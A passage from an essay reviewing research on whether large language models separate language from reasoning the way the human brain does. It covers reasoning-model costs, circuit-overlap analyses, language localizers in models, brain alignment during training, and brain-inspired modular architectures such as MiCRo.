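A study from her laboratory, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), prompted that interview. Andrea de Varda, who led the study, gave people and reasoning models the same problems, of seven types. He measured how long people took to answer and how many tokens the models wrote before answering. Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. The same pattern held across types. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, and puzzles that require inferring how one coloured grid turns into another took the most of both.

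The match within arithmetic doesn't require much resemblance between models and people, because a harder sum takes more steps for anyone who solves it step by step. The match across different types of problem is more interesting because, as Fedorenko points out, developers don't care whether their models solve problems as people do. De Varda noticed that the models' written steps often contained errors or nonsense even when the final answer was right. He suggests that the real computation probably happens in a non-linguistic form, as it does in people. That is a reasonable guess, but unreliable written steps are only indirect evidence for it.

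### The other functional domains

Mathematics is the easiest domain for this kind of training because a computer can often check the answer and reward the model for getting it right. Progress is harder to measure in other domains.

The most striking result on social uses of language concerns persuasion. "AI systems out-persuade expert humans" (Hackenburg et al., June 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But Mahowald and colleagues had in mind the somewhat different skill of working out what a speaker means and wants. A model might persuade by quickly producing many relevant arguments, with little insight into the listener.

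LLMs' world knowledge remains patchy. NPR (November 2026), in "AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters", reported a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date, including one in three of Claude's. Anthropic said that the test had partly used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive, but the nonprofit reported comparable results from the ordinary website. These errors differ from the failures of common sense that the original paper described, since voting rules vary from place to place and change after a model's training ends. Even so, reliability here lags well behind the progress in mathematics. LLMs' functional competence still seems uneven rather than weak.

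### Does claim 3 survive?

Claim 3 is about word prediction alone, so the original paper already contains a reply to most of these successes. Mahowald and colleagues pointed out that announcements that LLMs could reason about other people's beliefs were often about fine-tuned models. Reasoning models are an even clearer case, because their developers reward them for correct answers, a different objective from predicting text, and may also connect them to tools such as a proof checker.

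The reply works, but it makes claim 3 much less informative about the systems people use. In 2023, a reader could use the claim to predict what ChatGPT would get wrong. Now it mainly concerns an early stage in building a model. It still helps explain where an ability comes from, but it gives no reason to expect a finished LLM to reason badly.

The reply also has to apply the same standard to both competences. GPT-4, which outscored people at judging grammar, had been fine-tuned, as had both versions of GPT-3 in the exchange with Dentella and colleagues, so those results cannot show what word prediction achieves by itself. Better evidence comes from the BLiMP scores of models such as GPT-2, which support the claim that word prediction alone can teach a model grammar. Denning and colleagues applied the standard consistently by excluding models trained on human feedback, and they found a weakness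 in formal competence. The contrast between what word prediction does for the two competences is therefore clearer for grammar than for sentence meaning.

Researchers could test claim 3 by giving new problems in several wordings to a model trained only on word prediction, without tools. If the model reasoned and kept track of situations about as reliably as it handled verb agreement, that would count against the claim, because word prediction would have been enough.

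Such a result would be harder to interpret, because the web now contains many solutions written by reasoning models. A new model trained to predict that text would learn partly from the products of another model's reinforcement learning. A failure on the test could mislead in the opposite direction. If a model failed but became good at arithmetic after a little fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, it had most likely already learned arithmetic from word prediction, and the fine-tuning had only made the ability usable. To separate these possibilities, researchers need to know what text a model was trained on and what training came afterwards. Mahowald and colleagues made the same point in 2024, when they complained that secrecy around the latest GPT models made such checks difficult or impossible.

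## Should AI systems be divided into modules as the brain is?

Claim 4 is that an AI that uses language as people do may need separate mechanisms for language and for most other thinking, because the human brain handles them with different networks. Mahowald and colleagues describe two ways to get this separation. Designers can build in separate components for separate abilities (architectural modularity), or specialised parts can form on their own during training (emergent modularity).

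### What the brain's example supports

A feature of every human brain may have little to do with intelligence. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), which Fedorenko co-wrote, gives the example of the two hemispheres. All vertebrates have two, yet people who lose one to epilepsy surgery early in life can develop close to normal cognition with the other. Specialised networks might similarly be a way of saving energy, since the brain uses about a fifth of the body's supply and activating only a few neurons for each task uses less. LLMs face no such pressure, because their training doesn't penalise them for using more neurons.

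Another possible reason for specialisation does apply to machines. If the same neurons handle grammar and arithmetic, training that improves one can damage the other, and separate neurons prevent this. This is a good reason to expect some specialisation in any system that learns many skills, but the divisions needn't be the same as the brain's.

How much the brain's organization matters depends on the goal. Someone who only wants a capable system can ignore it and ask whether modular designs perform better. So far the most successful LLMs have been trained end to end, meaning that developers adjust the whole network together without assigning parts of it to particular abilities. As far as outsiders can tell, models progressed from failing at three-digit addition to doing research mathematics without a reasoning component modelled on the brain. This suggests that capability does not require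 architectural modularity. Emergent modularity is still possible, since a network trained as a whole may have developed specialized parts.

The brain is a better guide for someone who wants a humanlike system, but whether that system needs modules depends on what has to be humanlike. Humanlike behaviour doesn't strictly require them, since Mahowald and colleagues concede that a system without the brain's divisions could in principle have both competences. A scientific model of how the brain produces that behaviour does require them, almost by definition. The argument for modules is therefore strongest for a researcher who wants, for example, an artificial system that can lose its language and still do arithmetic, and weakest for a company that wants correct answers.

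Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, draw on the same brain evidence but conclude that language should serve as a model's input and output, not as the medium in which it computes. They point to models that reason in images or numerical states and beat step-by-step verbal reasoning on several tasks. Such a model would separate language from thought without having a module for each kind of thought.

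### Do tools and "experts" count?

An LLM connected to a calculator fits the definition of architectural modularity because its designers built in separate mechanisms. But the calculator does only the arithmetic. The LLM still has to work out from a word problem which numbers to multiply, write the expression and interpret the result. Code execution is similar. The computer runs the program reliably, but the LLM has to devise it, which is most of the reasoning.

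Giving an LLM tools is a useful division of labour, but it does not separate thought from language as the brain does. A person with global aphasia can still recognise a problem and solve it. If the LLM is removed from a tool-using system, the calculator can still multiply, but nothing is left to decide what to multiply.

Mixture-of-experts models contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Han and colleagues note that developers adopted this design mainly for efficiency, because the model uses only a fraction of its parameters on each token. Despite the name, that aim doesn't require one expert to handle grammar and another logic. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) examined Command A+, a Cohere model with 218 billion parameters and 128 experts, eight of which are active at a time alongside a shared expert. The researchers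 logged which experts the router chose, then disabled experts to see what the model lost. Most of the apparent modularity disappeared under this test.

### Searching for a language network

To find out whether modules emerge in LLMs, Badr AlKhamissi of the Swiss university EPFL and his co-workers used a localizer, the test neuroscientists use to find a person's language network. In *The LLM Language Network* (2025), they gave 18 LLMs sentences and lists of made-up words, and picked out the units (artificial neurons) whose activity differed most between the two. These units predicted human brain recordings better than random units did, and setting them to zero lowered the models' performance. The team took these units to be the models' counterpart of the language network. Attempts to find similar networks for reasoning gave mixed results.

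Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, object to the ablation, in which the team disabled units by setting their activity to zero. A unit's activity is seldom exactly zero, so this gives the rest of the model values it rarely receives, and performance can fall for that reason alone. The way the team chose units makes this problem worse. LLMs contain a few outlier neurons with activity up to 20 times that of their neighbours, and a search for large differences is likely to select them. Even rounding their values can be disastrous for a model. The damage might therefore come from disabling outliers rather than a language network. This is a serious alternative explanation, but Hanna and colleagues do not show that the selected units were outliers.

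### Comparing circuits

Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits instead. A circuit is a small part of a model that is enough to reproduce most of its performance on one task. They found circuits for ten main tasks:

- **Formal**: making a verb agree with its subject, matching "he" or "she" to a noun, using words like "ever" only where a negative allows them, naming a category ("Roses are a type of flower"), and making invented words singular or plural ("one trult", "two trults").
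- **Functional**: working out who received an object, remembering which box holds what, recalling the colour of an object in a list, completing a date so that a war ends after it starts, and naming a country's capital.

The five models were Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2, Mistral and OLMo, in versions with 2 to 8 billion parameters. All were base models, trained only on word prediction.

To find a circuit, the researchers pair each input with a corrupted version that calls for a different answer. "The keys on the cabinet" needs "are", while "The key on the cabinet" needs "is". They run the model on both and record its activity. They also define a score, $m$, for how strongly the model prefers the right answer. For every connection from one component $u$ to a later component $v$, they then estimate how much the score would change if $u$ sent its corrupted signal:

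$$\text{effect}_{u,v} \approx (z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v m$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the activity of $u$ on the original and corrupted inputs, and $\nabla_v m$ is how sensitive the score is to what $v$ receives. A connection matters if its signal differs between the two inputs and the answer depends on that difference. To improve accuracy, the researchers calculate this sensitivity at several points between the original and corrupted inputs.

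They keep the connections with the largest effects, in either direction, and feed corrupted signals through all the others. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that survives:

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\varnothing}{m - m_\varnothing}$$

In this formula, $m$ is the whole model's score, $m_C$ is the score with only the circuit intact, and $m_\varnothing$ is the score with everything corrupted. The researchers took the smallest circuit that reached 0.85. On average, the circuit for verb agreement used only 0.71% of a model's connections, and the one for coloured objects used 3.00%.

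They compared the circuits in two ways. Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of connections in the two circuits, then:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Cross-task faithfulness measures how well the circuit for one task performs another. It applies the faithfulness formula to $C_1$, the circuit for task 1, with the scores for task 2:

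$$F_{1 \to 2} = \frac{m_2(C_1) - m_2(\varnothing)}{m_2 - m_2(\varnothing)}$$

If LLMs had a single system for formal competence, as the brain seems to, circuits for formal tasks should score highly with each other and poorly with functional ones. The medians were:

| Tasks compared | Overlap | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
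| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 and 0.05, depending on direction |

There is hardly any division between formal and functional tasks when measured by circuit overlap. Circuits for formal tasks share little with those for functional tasks, but they also share little with each other. The higher overlaps are between tasks with narrower similarities, such as the three tasks about who or what is where, which average 0.27. A division does appear when measured by cross-task faithfulness. When the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all the formal tasks fell into one group. The division became clearer when they built circuits from individual neurons or whole components instead of connections.

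The measures give different results because overlap counts every connection equally. Two circuits may share only a few connections, but if those account for most of each circuit's performance, each circuit can partly perform the other's task. Overlap is also lower when circuits differ in size. At the average sizes given above, the overlap between the agreement circuit and the coloured-objects circuit would be at most about 0.24, even if the first lay entirely inside the second. Hanna and colleagues therefore defend cross-task faithfulness as a valid measure, though it is also biased, because a circuit can score well by leaving out parts of the model that make the right answer less likely.

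Even on the favourable measure, the typical formal circuit recovered only 11% of the model's performance on another formal task. The circuits for formal tasks are therefore somewhat alike, but they fall well short of a unified language system. The brain's language network, by contrast, responds about equally to grammar and word meaning.

The researchers also tested whether functional circuits overlapped with formal ones only because the functional questions were in English. Circuits for symbolic sums and for repeating random tokens, which involve no sentences, still overlapped with formal circuits by 0.09 on average. Much of what the circuits shared consisted of multilayer perceptrons, the blocks that process each token separately between attention steps. Every circuit included all of these blocks, but excluding the connections common to all circuits lowered the median overlap only from 0.11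 to 0.10.

The study used only small base models, which limits what it can show about claim 4. Hanna and colleagues chose them because Mahowald and colleagues had discussed models of that type, and because their method could not handle larger ones. They left out social reasoning, at which such models are generally poor. The functional tasks they kept have answers of a word or a number, so a model can solve them without a chain of reasoning. Where a model lacks an ability, there may be no circuit to find, and a lack of modules in a weak reasoner is weak evidence about whether a strong one has them.

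### Larger models look more modular

Han and colleagues studied six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They used a similar estimate to find the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for each task. Tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and tasks in different domains shared 3.0%. The team then disabled one task's neurons and tested the model on another task. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 when they were in different domains. Disabling language neurons cut accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4 points and on everything else by less than half a point, a pattern reminiscent of aphasia.

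This ablation replaced each neuron's activity with its value on an alternative version of the problem, so it avoids the objection to setting units to zero. In one model, the team also tried replacing the activity with zeros and with average values. The effects were smaller but still largest within each domain.

GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. This makes it less likely that the pattern merely reflects the different vocabulary of physical and social questions. It also suggests that the finer divisions develop along with the reasoning abilities, although GPT-2 differs from the larger models in many other ways.

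The result is the best evidence so far for emergent modularity, with some qualifications:

- The separation depends on looking at very few neurons. With the top 5%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them.
- Social reasoning was the least distinct domain. Disabling its neurons cut accuracy on other social tasks by only 7.9 points, and the contrast with other domains was not statistically significant.
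- The domains did not occupy separate regions. Their neurons mostly sat side by side in the same middle and late layers.
- The match with the brain is partly assumed, because many of the 46 tasks have never been tested in a scanner. The team grouped logic with arithmetic under the multiple demand network, for instance, although Kean and colleagues found that deduction draws on other areas. If models do use the same neurons for both, they differ from people here.

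All six models had also undergone instruction tuning, so the study can't isolate the effect of word prediction. Han and colleagues cite earlier findings that such tuning leaves most circuits in place. The study also doesn't establish that modularity makes a model better at anything, a question they leave to future work.

### When models come to resemble the language network

Brain alignment is how well a model's internal activity predicts recorded human brain activity. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) measured it at 34 checkpoints, or saved versions, from the training of each of eight Pythia models, which have between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they selected 128 units with the language localizer and fitted a linear formula to predict recordings of people's language areas from those units' activity. They tested the formula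 on stories or topics left out of the fitting.

Alignment rose sharply after about 128 million tokens of training, peaked at around 8 billion and then levelled off, although training continued to 300 billion. Grammar scores also levelled off early, while scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning kept rising. Across the five largest models, alignment tracked the grammar scores significantly more closely than the knowledge and reasoning scores.

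This fits the view that the language network mainly handles formal competence. But the study compared model units chosen for language with brain areas chosen for language, which favours that result. Also, any two curves that rise early and then flatten will correlate. Even untrained models reached about half the alignment of trained ones, apparently because their architecture already combines information across words.

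Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026) studied how an LLM's ability to predict brain activity changes during training, in *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*. As an LLM trains, it comes to predict activity better in the left hemisphere, the usual side for language, than in the right. To find out which skill emerges at the same time as this asymmetry, they compared ten checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B with brain scans of 49 English speakers listening to *The Little Prince*.

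The asymmetry appeared after around 10 billion tokens of training, just as the model began to prefer grammatical sentences and write well-formed text. It did not track progress in arithmetic, school science questions or common sense. It also did not track the ability to recognise correctly nested brackets, which the model learned earlier, so the asymmetry does not simply accompany whatever a model learns first. The pattern held in two Pythia models, and in French and Chinese, where both grammar and the asymmetry developed later because OLMo-2 had trained mostly on English.

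Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier warn against concluding that syntax alone drives brain alignment, because an earlier study found that changing a sentence's content words reduced alignment more than scrambling their order. Both studies of training examine when a model comes to resemble the language network, but they do not establish whether the resemblance belongs to a separate part of the model, the subject of claim 4.

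### Building the modules in

AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, tested architectural modularity directly. Their model, MiCRo, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, has four experts in every layer:

- a language expert, named for the language network;
- a logic expert, for the multiple demand network;
- a social expert, for the network that people use to think about other minds;
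- a world expert, for the default mode network, which is active in memory and daydreaming and helps people follow long stories.

The team started from an existing LLM, copied each layer four times and added a router that sends each token to one of the copies, called experts. First, they trained the experts on 3,055 worked examples. OpenAI's o1 had written the reasoning, and GPT-4o had labelled each sentence with the expert that should handle it. Next, they froze the experts and trained the router on the same examples. Finally, they fine-tuned the whole model on 939,000 ordinary examples without labels. The experts largely kept the specialisation they had learned from the small first set.

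Removing the logic expert caused large drops on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH, while removing the social expert slightly improved the scores. Removing the language expert hurt performance on every test, whereas global aphasia can leave arithmetic intact. This is not a fair comparison, because all the tests were in text and a model that had lost its language could not process the questions.

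The team compared MiCRo with an undivided model and with one that had the same four-way structure but no brain-based specialisation. Both baselines had the same total amount of training data. On GSM8K, a mathematics test called Minerva-Math and two broader tests, MMLU and BBH, MiCRo matched or beat the unspecialised four-way model. The version with one billion parameters gained significantly from specialisation, but the version with three billion did so only on some tests. Scores rose further when the team removed the least useful expert. For parts of MMLU and BBH, they tried different removals and reported the best result, which inflates the score, but they did the same for the unspecialised model. On CogBench, which compares models' choices with people's in psychology experiments, the one-billion-parameter version came closer to human behaviour than its baselines.

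The team also checked whether neuroscientists' localizer tests would find the right experts. The multiple demand test picked out the logic expert. The language test picked out the language expert in early layers but the world expert in later ones. The theory-of-mind test, which contrasts stories about people's beliefs with other stories, largely failed to pick out the social expert, although it did better in the larger model. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that a model may need to be good at social reasoning before a test can locate the ability. The test was also short, with 10 pairs of items against 240 for language and 100 for multiple demand. Polina Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) used a much larger set to study theory of mind in language models and still call their evidence only suggestive. MiCRo's router did send social questions to the social expert, so the problem may be the test.

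MiCRo is evidence that designers can build in brain-like divisions with little or no loss of performance, at least up to three billion parameters, the largest size the team tried. It does not show that a capable system needs them, because the undivided baseline remained competitive. The case for divisions is stronger if the goal is a humanlike system. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) extends the idea to six domains, including spatial and numerical processing. The researchers fine-tuned an expert for each domain, predicted which brain region it should resemble, and found better alignment with the corresponding systems.
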